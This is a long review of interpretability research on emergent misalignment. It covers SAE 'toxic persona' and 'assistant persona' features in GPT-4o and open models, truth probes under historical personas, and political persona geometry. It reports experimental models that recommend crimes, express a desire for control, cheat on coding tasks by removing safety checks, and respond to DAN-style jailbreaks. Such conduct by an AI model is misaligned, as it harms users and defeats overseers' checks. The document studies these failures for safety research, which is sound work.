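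Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues at OpenAI extended the experiment to eight other subjects, including health, law and car maintenance, in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025). For each subject, GPT-4o wrote 6,000 questions, each with a correct answer, an obviously wrong one and a subtly wrong one. Fine-tuning on either kind of wrong answer made GPT-4o broadly misaligned, while fine-tuning on correct answers did not. For instance, after training on bad car advice, the model suggested robbing a bank to a user who needed money quickly. The researchers' misalignment score was the percentage of answers to 44 test prompts that a language model judged malicious, illegal or unethical.

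Wang and colleagues got a similar result with reinforcement learning, giving the reasoning model o3-mini higher rewards for worse answers. A reward is a single number, so the model had no malicious text to imitate. They take this as a sign that training draws on something the model already represents. In its written reasoning, o3-mini sometimes referred to a "bad boy persona". This fits the persona selection model.

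### Model diffing

To look for such a character in GPT-4o's activations, Wang and colleagues compared the model before and after fine-tuning, an approach called model diffing.

1. They trained an SAE with 2.1 million features on the middle layer of GPT-4o's base model, using only pre-training text. They expected the important concepts to form in pre-training.
2. They ran the chat model and its fine-tuned versions on the 44 test prompts and averaged each feature's activation over the tokens, leaving out the system prompt. For each feature they calculated

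   change = (mean activation after fine-tuning) − (mean activation before)

3. They averaged this change over nine misaligned models, trained on insecure code or on obviously wrong advice, and ranked the features. The feature with the largest increase is #1, the next is #2, and so on. They kept the top 1,000.
4. They steered the original GPT-4o with each of these features, adjusting the strength so that no more than 10% of the answers were incoherent. They kept the ten features that produced the most misalignment and checked that subtracting them made misaligned models behave better.
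5. They read the texts on which each of the ten was most active and gave it a label.

Feature #10, called the "toxic persona" feature, had the strongest steering effect. None of the nine features that rose more than #10 made the final ten, but #573, which rose less, did. So a large increase after fine-tuning is a poor guide to what causes the misalignment. The method also uses one fixed dictionary for all the models, which makes them easy to compare but can't reveal a representation that fine-tuning has created.

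### What feature #10 represents

In web text, feature #10 is most active on quotations from morally questionable people. Examples in OpenAI's *Toward understanding and preventing misalignment generalization* (2025) include a war criminal who jokes about his attacks and a schemer in fan fiction. In chats, it is most active on jailbreaks that tell the model to adopt a persona without rules, such as "Do Anything Now" (DAN). It is often most active on ordinary words rather than offensive ones, so it seems to track who is speaking over a long passage.

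Steering the original GPT-4o with feature #10 makes it answer like a comically evil character. Steering in the opposite direction suppresses misalignment in the fine-tuned models, almost completely after training on insecure code but less well after training on bad legal advice. OpenAI calls steering a "blunt instrument" because answers sometimes break off or stop making sense at the strengths needed.

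Another experiment suggests why fine-tuning would activate this feature. When Wang and colleagues steered the original model with #10, it got better at predicting the answers in all the training sets of wrong advice and worse on almost all the sets of correct advice. Making the toxic persona more active is therefore one way for the model to fit the wrong advice. Because that persona comes with other habits, the model would then also behave badly on other subjects.

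### Feature #10 as a warning sign

The increase in #10 separated every misaligned model from every aligned one in the set, even when the researchers used one prompt instead of 44. This is partly a result of how they found #10, which was by looking for features that rose in nine of those misaligned models. The models trained on subtly wrong advice are a fairer test because they weren't used to rank the features, and #10 identified them too.

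The researchers then mixed good and bad answers in different proportions. Misaligned answers appeared once 25% of the data was bad for health advice, but only at 75% for code. The activation of #10 had already increased substantially at 5%, when the misalignment score was still zero. A developer could use this to spot contaminated data that the usual test would miss. Each proportion was a separate training run, so the result shows that the activation rises at a lower proportion of bad data, not that it rises earlier in training. A model trained on 5% bad data might never misbehave. The misalignment score is also only one behavioural test. As the share of insecure code grew, the score on a test for vulnerable code rose above its baseline before the scores on tests of broader misbehaviour did.

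Feature #10 was also more active in a version of GPT-4o that had learned to cheat on coding tasks. That model scored 0% for misalignment, but it was more likely to remove safety checks or to give confident answers that required tools it didn't have. Steering with #10 increased the removal of safety checks but not the confident answers, so the feature can accompany a problem without causing it.

Feature #10 and the misalignment score measure related but different things, so the feature can also miss problems. After fine-tuning on human-written answers, GPT-4o gave some misaligned replies, mostly when its text was also becoming garbled, but #10 was barely active. In contrast, #10 stayed above its original level when the researchers used correct health advice to repair a model they had trained on insecure code, even though the model's misalignment score fell to 0.5% after 35 training steps.

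### Ten features with different effects

Six of the ten features concern sarcasm or something close to it, such as satire, understatement and scathing reviews. Another three are active on fiction or first-person narrative. Their directions are more similar than those of random features, but they are not duplicates.

Steering with different features causes different misbehaviour. Feature #10 makes GPT-4o recommend more illegal acts but does not increase its factual errors, while feature #31, for sarcasm and satire, does. Feature #55, for sarcasm in fiction, has the strongest effect on absurd answers. Fine-tuned models also misbehave in different ways. Those trained on insecure code more often express a desire for control, while those trained on bad advice more often give harmful advice.

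Wang and colleagues scored each fine-tuned model on several categories of misbehaviour, then did the same for the original model steered with each feature in turn. No fine-tuned model's profile of scores matched that of any single feature, though combinations of features may match better. For instance, obviously wrong advice activated feature #55 more than subtly wrong advice did, and models trained on the obviously wrong advice gave more absurd answers. However, this comparison used only one training run per dataset, and the researchers say they only partly understand how the features relate to behaviour.

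The method of selection also affects which feature comes out on top. In *Debugging misaligned completions with sparse-autoencoder latent attribution* (Dupre la Tour and Mossing, 2025), two of the same researchers estimated how much each feature contributed to a particular answer:

δ = −(g · d) × ((a − ā) · d)

Here d is the feature's direction, a is the activation at a token and ā is the average activation over many prompts. The gradient g is how the loss on the answer changes with the activation, and a lower loss means a more likely answer. If a feature is 4 units above its average and each extra unit lowers the loss by 0.5, its δ is 2. A feature at its average has a δ of 0, even if activating it would strongly affect the answer. The researchers averaged δ over tokens, then compared the averages for misaligned and aligned answers to the same prompts.

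Researchers using 35 pairs of answers from a model trained on bad health information found a different leading feature, which is active on heated political argument and which they called "provocative". Of all the features tested in this experiment, including the 100 with the largest increases in activation, it induced misalignment most strongly. It was also the leading feature in a separate study of a model that validated users' beliefs when it shouldn't have. A researcher who started with this method might have concluded that emergent misalignment was mainly about provocation, with toxic characters as a special case.

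The toxic persona account also faces a behavioural objection. *Persona-Model Collapse in Emergent Misalignment* reports that the answers of models trained on insecure code cluster near the top of the rating scale, quite unlike those of models that only role-play toxic personas. Fine-tuning may damage the model's ability to portray a character consistently, even if it activates the same features as role play.

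### The "assistant persona" feature

The earlier search covered only features that became more active. In December 2025, OpenAI's *Helpful assistant features suppress emergent misalignment* examined the 1,000 features whose activity decreased most after training on bad advice. It numbers them by size of decrease, starting with #-1 for the largest.

Feature #-1 is most active on explanatory web articles that resemble ChatGPT's usual tone. In chats, its activation peaks at the marker that opens the assistant's turn, where it is the most active feature in the dictionary. It is also slightly active on "ChatGPT" in the system prompt and on "you" in the user's message. Steering towards it makes answers clear and practical, while steering away makes them whimsical and abstract. The post therefore calls #-1 the "assistant persona" feature.

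Adding feature #-1 reduced misalignment and incoherence to below 1% in all the misaligned models. No other feature restored alignment as well, and the others made the text less coherent. Several of the next best features relate to answering questions or giving advice.

Subtracting these features from the original model had much less effect. Many of the features that best restored good behaviour could hardly make a normal model misaligned, but the toxic and sarcastic features could do both. OpenAI therefore distinguishes features that actively drive misalignment from those that protect against it.

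This asymmetry makes sense if losing the Assistant does not determine which character replaces it. On the Assistant Axis, an angel and a demon were about equally far from the Assistant, and a model without #-1 seems to become whimsical rather than wicked. But the experiment used one fixed steering strength, and other features may compensate when only one is subtracted. Steering with #-1 reduced the misalignment, but this does not prove that a decrease in #-1 caused it. A strong push towards practical advice at every token could suppress a toxic persona even if something else had caused it.

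### A partial replication in Llama and Qwen

Andy Arditi and Runjin Chen looked for similar features in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct while the OpenAI team was working on GPT-4o, and published their results as *Finding "misaligned persona" features in open-weight models* (2025). They fine-tuned both models on bad medical advice, but used different dictionaries and a different way to select features than the OpenAI team.

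| | GPT-4o | Llama and Qwen |
|---|---|---|
| Model used to train the SAE | base model | chat model |
| Training text | pre-training text only | about 70% pre-training text, 30% chats, 0.5% misaligned data |
| Features | 2.1 million | about 131,000 |
| Activations compared | average over the whole prompt | last token before the reply |

Arditi and Chen subtracted the original model's mean activation from the fine-tuned model's, then looked for the features with directions closest to the difference. From the top 200 in each model, they chose ten that seemed relevant to misalignment. Llama had features for evil versions of the DAN jailbreak, for "opposite" characters such as AntiGPT and for psychological manipulation. Qwen had features for sarcasm, cruelty and fictional villains.

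None of these features dominates the change. The highest cosine between a chosen feature and the overall shift was 0.134 in Llama and 0.141 in Qwen, so only about 2% of the shift's squared length (the cosine squared) lies along that feature in each model.

Even so, ablating all ten features at one layer considerably reduced misaligned answers in both models without making the text less coherent. Some misaligned answers remained, so other features or layers must also contribute. The experiment did not include ablating ten random features for comparison, so it is unclear how much of the reduction was specific to these ten.

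Many of the same features also became more active after training on good medical advice. They rose more after bad advice, but the researchers were surprised by how small the difference was. They suggested, with very low confidence, that the original chat model suppresses these features and that any fine-tuning weakens the suppression. A warning system therefore can't rely on an increase alone. Its developer would need to know how much the feature normally rises after harmless training on the same subject.

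The results were fairly stable when Arditi and Chen repeated the fine-tuning with three random seeds. All ten chosen Llama features were in the top 200 every time. In Qwen, five of the ten were in the top 200 every time, and nine were at least twice. But Arditi and Chen used the same dictionary throughout.

### Four open models and a stricter comparison

In August 2026, Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues studied the same two models, along with Gemma 2 9B and Gemma 3 27B, in *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*. They trained one version of each model on bad medical, legal or security advice and another on good advice about the same subject, then compared the two. Changes that any medical training would cause largely cancel out in this comparison, which addresses the problem Arditi and Chen had found.

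Most of the 200 features that increased the most had no obvious connection to misalignment, and some concerned only the format of a prompt. But in all four models the list also included features for jailbreaks, sarcasm, manipulation and role play, while features for refusals, empathy and the assistant's identity decreased. The researchers used the descriptions to select 25 to 39 features per model, then steered the well-behaved versions with each feature. The table gives the highest percentage of misaligned answers that steering produced while no more than 10% of answers were incoherent.

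| Model | Features steered | Features that induced misalignment | Strongest feature | Highest rate with steering | Highest rate after fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 27B | 29 | 9 | harmful jailbreak persona | 62% | 35% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 39 | 7 | villainous declarations, nearly tied with moralising about gender | 36% | 28% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 33 | 4 | propagandistic praise | 25% | 27% |
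| Qwen2.5 7B | 25 | 5 | ends that justify the means | 16% | 27% |

One in five of the selected features could induce misalignment on its own, while random features from the same top 200 almost never did. In the three smaller models, the random features' highest misalignment rates averaged 0.2% or less, compared with 2.2% to 4.6% for the selected features. Reading the descriptions therefore helped to find features that induce misalignment.

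As in GPT-4o, the size of the increase did not predict the effect of steering. The jailbreak persona in Gemma 3, the strongest feature in the study, ranked only between 87th and 120th by size of increase, depending on the subject. The features that best induced misalignment were also not always the best at removing it. Subtracting the jailbreak persona reduced misaligned answers from 35% to 5% after bad medical advice, but only from 25% to 16% after bad legal advice. In Gemma 2, subtracting the feature for villainous declarations brought the rate below 1% for all three subjects.

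Vetter and colleagues also found features that resemble GPT-4o's protective ones. In Llama, adding a feature for claims about being an assistant reduced the rate of misaligned answers after bad medical advice from 23% to under 2%. This supports half of the asymmetry, but they did not subtract such features from well-behaved models, so the other half remains untested outside GPT-4o.

### What makes two features the same

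Three of the four Llama features that induced misalignment, and one of the five Qwen features, also appear in Arditi and Chen's lists. These are the same features, since both teams used the same dictionaries and the index numbers match. The overlap shows that the features matter under different training data and selection methods, but not that they would reappear in another dictionary.

The link between GPT-4o's #10 and Gemma 3's jailbreak persona is much weaker. Vetter and colleagues call the two features "similar" because both are active on jailbreaks that request an evil character and both make the model talk like a villain. Cosine similarity between features from different models isn't meaningful, so the comparison relies on descriptions, and a short description can fit several features. In Llama alone, #10 could correspond to the feature for evil DAN prompts, toxic role play, or grandiose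 and supremacist language. The dictionaries also differ in size, which makes a one-to-one match less likely.

A stronger case that #10 and the jailbreak persona match would need to show that they are active on the same passages when both models read the same large collection of texts, produce similar patterns of misbehaviour under steering, and rise and fall after the same kinds of fine-tuning. No one has compared them in this way. The existing results support the broader claim that all five models have features for villainous or rule-breaking characters, and that some of these features can cause misalignment.

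### Tracing the features to web documents

If these features come from pre-training, certain kinds of text should activate them. Vetter and colleagues ran their models on a million web documents and, for each of 23 features, ranked the documents by the feature's average activation, a form of data attribution. The top documents, many of them from blogs and fan sites, included descriptions of fictional villains, accounts of coercion and abuse, and sarcastic political commentary. The developers have not published the models' pre-training data, so the researchers used an open collection instead. This means they can show what kind of text activates a feature but can't identify the documents that created it.

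Fine-tuning the models on a feature's top 1,000 documents increased that feature's activation in 21 of 23 cases but did not make the models coherently misaligned. Cleaning up the documents for three of the features and presenting them as answers to questions did not produce coherent misalignment either. Misaligned answers stayed below 5%, and the higher rates came with a lot of incoherent text.

The result changed when GPT-4o-mini wrote new questions and answers inspired by the same documents. After training on 1,000 of these pairs, Gemma 3 gave misaligned answers 10.4% of the time, compared with 4.0% when the pairs were based on random documents. The content therefore matters, but the form does too, possibly because of the question-and-answer format or something about text written by a language model. The failure with human text also matches the GPT-4o finding that human-written data barely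 activated #10.

Synthetic pairs based on documents that activate Gemma 3's jailbreak persona also raised misalignment in Gemma 2, to 10.8%. The same content can therefore affect both models, though possibly through different features.

### Removing persona directions during training

Steering a model after training can't show whether it needed a persona direction to become misaligned. Nadaf tested this in Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct, without an SAE. The model read identical answers after two system prompts, one describing a reckless speaker and the other a cautious one. The differences in its activations gave four main directions for each of four subjects. These sets of directions overlapped far more than random ones would, which suggests that the model already had a shared representation of reckless speakers before any bad training.

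Nadaf then removed these directions from the activations throughout fine-tuning. Misaligned answers fell from 27.7% to zero, whereas removing the same number of random directions made no difference. Adding the directions to the original model raised misalignment to as much as 45.4%. But the removal also stopped the model from learning the narrow bad behaviour in the training data, which may be why broad misalignment did not appear.

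Drake and Eberstadt (2026), in *Transplanting, inverting, and preventing a misalignment persona*, got a different result when they steered away from a single persona direction during training. This raised misalignment after fine-tuning on bad medical advice from about 19% to 28% in Qwen2.5-32B, and from about 24% to 50% in Qwen2.5-7B. Steering with random directions did not have this effect. This may be the reverse of what happened when Chen and colleagues added persona vectors during fine-tuning, because subtracting the direction could force the weights to supply more of the trait.

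The training method also matters. When Drake and Eberstadt trained Qwen2.5-32B on insecure code using LoRA, which trains a small set of added weights, the persona direction was activated and 3.4% of answers were misaligned. When they updated all the weights on the same data, the direction was not involved and only 0.3% of answers were misaligned. Yet Wang and colleagues had updated all of GPT-4o's weights on insecure code and found both misalignment and an active toxic persona feature. The effect of the training method in one model therefore doesn't predict its effect in another.

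## Historical personas and the model's representation of truth

A model playing Charles Darwin will state that light travels through the luminiferous aether, a medium physicists no longer believe exists. A model with emergent misalignment may defend a dictator's crimes. Both make false statements, but the text alone doesn't show whether the model represents them as true. *Still no lie detector for LLMs* points out that asking the model directly isn't reliable either, because models make things up and can lie. Sturgeon and colleagues compared the two cases using truth probes, which are linear probes that separate true statements from false ones.

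### How a truth probe works

For training data, *The Geometry of Truth* (Marks and Tegmark, 2023) uses simple statements, made by filling in templates such as "The city of [city] is in [country]" with correct and incorrect names. Other statements give the meanings of Spanish words or compare numbers. Marks and Tegmark ran each statement through a model and recorded the residual stream at the final punctuation mark, where information about the whole sentence seems to collect. A linear probe fitted to these activations scores a new statement with activation a as w · a + b, where a positive score means "probably true".

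Truth probes pick up something beyond how likely a text is. Truth and likelihood coincide in statements such as "Paris is in France", but they can differ in negated ones. After "The city of Paris is not in", LLaMA-2-70B considers France the most probable country, which makes the sentence false. Marks and Tegmark also trained a probe to separate likely text from unlikely text, and it did worse than chance at identifying true statements in datasets where they tend to be improbable. In LLaMA-2-13B, adding one truth direction to the activations for false translations moved the model 85% of the way towards labelling them true as confidently as it labels correct translations.

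Marks and Tegmark used only uncontroversial statements, so they could not separate "true" from "commonly believed". The distinction matters for a persona from 1882, when common beliefs were different.

A probe might also pick up what a person mentioned in the text would believe. *Truth-value judgment in language models* (Schouten, Bloem and colleagues, 2024) reviews this criticism. Its data avoided mentioning specific people, but irrelevant sentences placed before a statement could still change the probe's score for that statement. Joshi et al. (2024) suggest that truth might be readable from a model because pre-training text comes from truthful and untruthful groups of authors, and the model may learn to infer which kind of group wrote the text. If they are right, the truth direction is partly a persona direction, and a change of persona could move a statement along it without altering any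 stored fact.

The choice of layer also matters. In *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs* (2026), a probe trained on simple factual statements separated true statements from false ones almost perfectly from layer 4 onwards. But up to layer 10 it ranked the negated versions almost exactly backwards, and it handled them well only in the middle layers.

### What Darwin would have believed

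It is hard to say what a fictional villain is supposed to think about chemistry. Historical figures are easier, because their period's mistakes are known and a modern model has learned the correct answers. Sturgeon and colleagues sorted statements by whether they are true today and whether the persona would have accepted them. For Darwin, the four groups include these examples:

| | Darwin would accept | Darwin would reject |
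|---|---|---|
| False today | The aether transmits light | The Sun orbits the Earth |
| True today | Species evolve by natural selection | The continents drift |

The main comparison is between the two kinds of falsehood. Both are false today and cover similar topics, so they should differ mainly in the persona's opinion of them. A language model wrote 120 statements of each kind for each persona, so the labels depend on that model's account of what people believed at the time.

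The 15 personas include Marie Curie, Thucydides, Richard Nixon and unnamed characters such as a 1930s radio engineer. The researchers worked mainly with Llama 3.3 70B, repeated the experiments on Qwen 3 8B, and created each persona in four ways:

1. A system prompt describes the character, the period, a manner of speaking and the limits of the character's knowledge.
2. Up to 32 biographical questions and answers come before the test, without naming the person.
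3. Fine-tuning trains the model on in-character answers to 300 general questions, such as whether people can truly change.
4. Open Character Training, a more intensive published method, shapes the model's character using written principles.

For comparison, the researchers used models that had become emergently misaligned after training on bad medical advice. They tested these models on a separate set of statements in 13 categories, ranging from the denial of historical atrocities to plain facts.

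Llama adopted the persona in 100% of answers with a system prompt and in 98.4% after persona fine-tuning, as rated by a language model. The biographical facts induced the persona about half the time, with rates of 80% to 100% for some famous people and zero for some obscure ones. A failure to adopt the persona therefore can't explain a weak effect on the probe under prompting or fine-tuning.

### A small shift and a consistent gap

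To compare models, the researchers rescaled the probe's scores so that known falsehoods averaged 0 and known truths averaged 1. On this scale, persona fine-tuning moved believed falsehoods only about 0.05 towards "true", compared with 0.124 for character training and 0.28 for emergent misalignment.

These figures are not strictly comparable. The one for character training comes from layer 30 and the one for emergent misalignment from layer 56. At layer 56, persona fine-tuning has a value of −0.03 and character training 0.20, so the order is the same. Results from layer 56 are also more reliable. The researchers trained their probe on plain text but applied it to text in chat format, where it ranked a true statement above a false one 92% of the time at layer 56 but did no better than chance at layers 24 to 30. The emergent misalignment figure also averages only the two categories that moved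 most, denial of atrocities and praise for the people responsible, while plain facts moved by only 0.01.

Yet all four methods seemed to protect the persona's own false beliefs. Sturgeon and colleagues measured this with a protection gap:

gap = (change in score of believed falsehoods) − (change in score of rejected falsehoods)

At layer 56 of Llama, the gap was 0.86 with a system prompt, 0.46 with biographical facts, 0.93 after persona fine-tuning and 0.56 after character training. It was positive for all 15 personas under the first three methods and for 14 of them after character training.

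The gap of 0.86 under prompting is in raw probe scores, which have no fixed limits, so it can't be read as a gap on a scale from 0 to 1. An earlier release of the data from *When Roleplaying, Do Models Believe What They Say?* (2026) includes a sample entry for Darwin in which believed falsehoods have a mean score of −2.35 and a standard deviation of 5.14. The results for character training allow a rough conversion. The gap at layer 56 is 0.56 in raw scores, and 0.04 on the 0-to-1 scale when the researchers used the original model's probe. If both figures come from the same probe, one unit on the 0-to-1 scale equals about 14 raw units, and the gap of 0.86 is only about 0.06 on that scale.

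The gap can also be positive when nothing moves towards "true". The raw scores for a system prompt at layer 30 illustrate this:

| Statements | Average change in score |
|---|---|
| True, unrelated to the persona | −2.38 |
| False, persona would reject | −1.88 |
| True, persona would accept | −1.61 |
| False, persona would believe | −0.91 |

Every group scored as less true than before, but the believed falsehoods fell least. The gap at this layer is −0.91 − (−1.88) = 0.97. The probe works poorly on chat text at layer 30, so the general fall may be due to the probe rather than any loss of confidence in facts. The two results are compatible because one measures how far believed falsehoods moved towards "true" and the other measures how they moved relative to other falsehoods. The relative shift is consistent across personas but small.

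The effect is also less specific to each persona than the word "protects" suggests. At layer 30 of Llama, the gap was 0.88 with biographical facts about the persona. It was still 0.67 with facts about the other 14 personas, and about 0.35 with neutral encyclopedia-style facts. So roughly three quarters of the effect appeared without the right person's biography, perhaps because any talk of historical people favours old-fashioned claims. The effect was more specific in Qwen, where only the matching biography produced a positive average gap, and it did so for 13 of the 15 personas.

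To check whether the truth probe simply detects what the persona would say, the researchers trained a second probe to tell believed falsehoods from rejected ones. This second probe was 95.2% accurate, but its direction had a cosine of only −0.003 with the truth direction, so the two probes rely on largely separate information. The protection was also one-sided, because prompts, biographical facts and persona fine-tuning did not significantly lower the scores of truths the persona would have rejected, such as continental drift, relative to truths it would have accepted. Only character training did, and on Llama the effect appeared only with a retrained probe. In a behavioural test, though, the character-trained Llama denied modern truths 37.5 percentage points more often than the original model.

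### Rotation of the truth direction

The original truth direction may not work as well after fine-tuning, so the researchers trained a new probe on each fine-tuned model and compared its direction with the original.

| Model | Training | Layer | Cosine with original direction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | persona fine-tuning | 30 | 0.97 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | persona fine-tuning | 56 | 0.82 |
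| Llama 3.3 70B | emergent misalignment | 56 | 0.58 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | character training | 56 | 0.40 |
| Qwen 3 8B | emergent misalignment | 24 | 0.49 |
| Qwen 2.5 14B | emergent misalignment | 32 | 0.35 |

Suppose a model's average activations for true and false statements are 10 units apart along its truth direction. If fine-tuning rotates this direction so that its cosine with the old one is 0.58, and the distance stays the same, the averages are only 5.8 units apart along the old direction. A researcher using a probe trained before fine-tuning could then mistake the rotation for the model losing confidence in true statements.

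Sturgeon and colleagues contrast the 0.58 for emergent misalignment with the 0.97 for persona fine-tuning, and suggest that emergent misalignment changes the model's worldview while persona fine-tuning points the model to a character it already contains. But these two figures come from different layers. At layer 56 they are 0.58 and 0.82, a smaller but still clear difference. Character training rotated the direction further than emergent misalignment did but moved falsehoods less far towards "true", so the amount of rotation is a poor measure of how much a model's apparent beliefs have changed.

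A retrained probe may pick up a different property, such as the topic of the statements. To check this, the researchers applied the original probe and scale to the misaligned models. The shift for atrocity denial grew from 0.29 to 0.48 in Llama and from 0.16 to 0.52 in Qwen 3 8B, so the new probes did not create the shift.

The result for character training held up less well under the same check, with the gap in Llama shrinking from 0.20 to 0.04. Most of this drop seems to come from the scale. When the researchers kept the original direction but reset the 0 and 1 points using the trained model's own activations, the gap was 0.39 and positive for all 15 personas. In a further test, they removed the direction that separates believed from rejected falsehoods, and 61% of the gap remained. The shift after character training is probably real, but its estimated size depends heavily on the measurement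 method.

The cosines themselves also need care. Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues (2026), in *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis*, trained probes on several kinds of truth, including definitions, logic and ethics, and tested each probe on the others. The ordinary cosine between two probes explained 56% of the variance in how well they transferred. A weighted version explained 98%:

weighted cosine = (w₁ᵀ Σ w₂) / √((w₁ᵀ Σ w₁)(w₂ᵀ Σ w₂))

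Σ is the covariance matrix of the test activations, which records how much they vary in each direction. The probes (1, 1) and (1, −1), for example, have an ordinary cosine of 0. If the first coordinate has a variance of 100, the second has a variance of 1, and the two are uncorrelated, the probes' weighted cosine is (100 − 1) / (100 + 1), or 0.98. They sort nearly all statements the same way because they differ only in a coordinate that hardly varies. Two probes with a cosine of 0.58 could likewise behave almost identically. Sturgeon and colleagues also applied the old probe to the new model, which is a more direct test.

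### Defending a claim and reasoning from it

The behavioural tests adapt a method from *Believe It or Not* (Slocum, Minder et al., 2025), which planted false facts in models and measured how firmly the models held them. In the persona version, the model first asserts a false claim. In one test, the user then objects that many experts disagree, and another language model judges whether the model defends its claim. In the other, the user asks a question whose answer depends on the claim, and the judge decides whether the reply is consistent with the claim.

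After persona fine-tuning, Llama defended a falsehood only 14.2% of the time when its persona would have believed it, and reasoned from it 34.5% of the time. When challenged, its Darwin withdrew a claim about the aether without leaving the role, saying that he was no physicist and should not have spoken with such certainty. The instructions for this Darwin describe him as modest and ready to acknowledge uncertainty, so some retractions may be in character. Modesty can't fully explain the low rate, though, because the fine-tuned personas defended claims 64.9% of the time when they were true and accepted in the persona's period, compared with 0.5% when they were false and rejected in that period.

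Character training raised the rate for believed falsehoods to 62% in Llama and 42% in Qwen. Llama with emergent misalignment defended its misaligned falsehoods 56% of the time, but ordinary true statements only 35% of the time. Judged by these replies alone, character training and emergent misalignment look about equally deep, although emergent misalignment affected the truth probe more.

The misaligned models also had more training data than the personas. To make the comparison fairer, the researchers trained an Ada Lovelace persona on as many examples as a misaligned model, 7,049, with the same settings. In Llama, the persona defended its false claims 3.3% of the time, against 45.8% for the misaligned model, and reasoned from them 25.8% of the time, against 90.8%. The amount of training therefore doesn't explain the difference, at least for this character.

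The probe results partly match the behavioural results for individual statements. For the fine-tuned personas, the rate of defence rose from about 7% for statements one standard deviation below the mean probe score to 27% for those one standard deviation above it, though the correlation was only 0.21. The misaligned model showed no such relationship within categories of statements. Misaligned models also defended many false claims in the harmless control categories, where probe scores had hardly changed. The challenge test therefore partly measures a general reluctance to back down from falsehoods.

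Acting on a claim in one role also does not show that a model believes it in every role. In *To what extent is Qwen3-32B predicting its persona?*, researchers trained a model on documents saying that Qwen3 believes a certain claim even though it is false. The model then acted as though it believed the claim when the system prompt identified it as Qwen3, but not otherwise. Testing the model only with that prompt would have made the belief look general.

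### When context alone changes the score

In other experiments, prompts moved truth-probe scores much further than these historical personas did. Slocum and colleagues also used Llama 3.3 70B, but their system prompts gave arguments for a false claim, such as that cakes bake best at 450°F, instead of assigning a character. Except for the most blatant falsehoods, their probe tended to classify the planted claim as true and the correct one as false. The models still often gave up the planted claim when another model argued against it. A model can therefore readily abandon a claim that the probe scores as true, while a character-trained model can defend a claim whose score has moved only a little towards "true".

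Role play can have a similar effect over a conversation. In *Linear representations in language models can change dramatically over a conversation*, Lampinen, Li and colleagues (2026) fitted a probe on yes-or-no questions about general facts, then had Gemma 3 27B process a scripted conversation about its own consciousness. Before the conversation, the probe scored denying that the model has subjective experience as more factual than claiming that it does. By the end, this order had reversed, while general science facts scored roughly the same as before. When a script had two copies of a model argue about whether they were conscious, the scores swung back and forth with each speaker. Lampinen and colleagues conclude that the representation follows the role being played and that the model's knowledge has not fundamentally changed.

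They found much weaker effects after clearly labelled stories, and little change in the 4B version of Gemma. These results may differ from those for the historical personas because of the model, the place in the text where researchers recorded the activations, or the conversation itself. In the scripts, the model appears to have already made the disputed claims several times, whereas with a system prompt it is only told who it is.

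Truth probes can also fail when a model is told to be dishonest. Ying and colleagues paired true and false statements with an instruction to pretend to be a dishonest person, and labelled the false statements as the expected response. A probe that tracked literal truth would have ranked nearly every pair backwards, and one that tracked the instruction would have ranked nearly every pair correctly. Probes trained on ordinary statements did neither and performed close to chance. A probe trained on all the types of data together worked well, which suggests that a more general truth direction exists but that simple statements about cities or science are not enough to find it. Prompting with historical personas may therefore have barely changed the model's representation of truth, or it may have changed it in a way that a probe trained on plain statements could not detect.

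## Political personas and the relations between concepts

Liberals and conservatives in the United States disagree about questions that are still contested, whereas a model playing Darwin has to defend claims that almost everyone now rejects. They also disagree about which qualities belong together, for example whether strength goes with strictness. *Persona Perspectives* (Kozlowski, Mintz and Lee, 2026) examines what happens to these associations inside a language model when it adopts a political persona. It treats the persona as a context that changes how the model's other concepts relate to one another, while most persona research looks for a direction that represents the persona itself. If this is right, a truth probe trained without a persona could give different readings when the model adopts one, even though the probe's direction stays the same.

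### Thirty-three axes for each persona

The researchers mainly used Llama 3.1 8B. They told it to "Respond as an American liberal Democrat" or "Respond as an American conservative Republican", and compared these personas with a helpful AI assistant and with an empty system prompt. Under each prompt, they put the 10,000 most common English words into five short requests, such as one asking what the word means to the model. They recorded the residual stream at the last token of each request, averaged it across the five requests for each word, and kept 9,493 words for analysis. Most results come from layer 24 of 32.

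They then built 33 semantic axes, which run between opposites such as good and bad, soft and hard, or liberal and conservative. Each axis is a contrast vector averaged over ten pairs of words. If h(w) is the activation for the word w under one system prompt, then

axis = average over ten pairs of (h(positive word) − h(negative word))

Every system prompt has its own set of axes, so the good–bad axis has a liberal version and a conservative one. The alignment of two axes is their cosine similarity, and 33 axes give 528 pairs.

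Suppose activations have two coordinates and each axis is the difference between the activations for one pair of words. Without a persona, "liberal" is at (1, 0), "conservative" at (−1, 0), "good" at (0, 1) and "bad" at (0, −1). The liberal–conservative axis is then (2, 0) and the good–bad axis is (0, 2), with a cosine of 0 between them. If a liberal persona moves "liberal" to (1, 0.5) and "conservative" to (−1, −0.5), the liberal–conservative axis becomes (2, 1) and the cosine rises to 0.45.

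If the persona added the same vector to every word, the cosine would stay at 0, because the added vector would cancel in each subtraction. A change in the cosine therefore means the persona has moved different words in different ways. The change could still start with a single persona direction in an early layer, since later layers can turn one added vector into different changes for different words. This would fit Xu's finding that the effects of a persona and a task are nearly additive in early and middle layers. In Llama, the political rearrangement appears about halfway through the network and strengthens in later layers.

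### What changes between liberal and conservative

Without a system prompt, a word's position between liberal and conservative is almost uncorrelated with its position between good and bad (0.02 across the 9,493 words). The correlation rises to only 0.21 with the helpful-assistant prompt, but to 0.75 under the liberal persona, where words closer to "liberal" are also closer to "good". The relation reverses under the conservative persona, where words closer to "conservative" are closer to "good", with a correlation of 0.79.

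The axes themselves show the same reversal. The table gives the cosine between the liberal–conservative axis and the five axes whose relation to it changed most. The cosine is positive when the listed quality goes with "liberal" and negative when it goes with "conservative". Without a system prompt, all five cosines were between −0.03 and 0.10.

| Quality (and its opposite) | Liberal persona | Conservative persona |
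|---|---|---|
| Us (them) | 0.52 | −0.48 |
| Successful (unsuccessful) | 0.40 | −0.45 |
| Good (bad) | 0.39 | −0.47 |
| Wise (foolish) | 0.39 | −0.37 |
| Strong (weak) | 0.37 | −0.46 |

These cosines are smaller than the correlations across words because a correlation, like the weighted cosine that Ying and colleagues used, gives more weight to directions in which the activations vary a lot.

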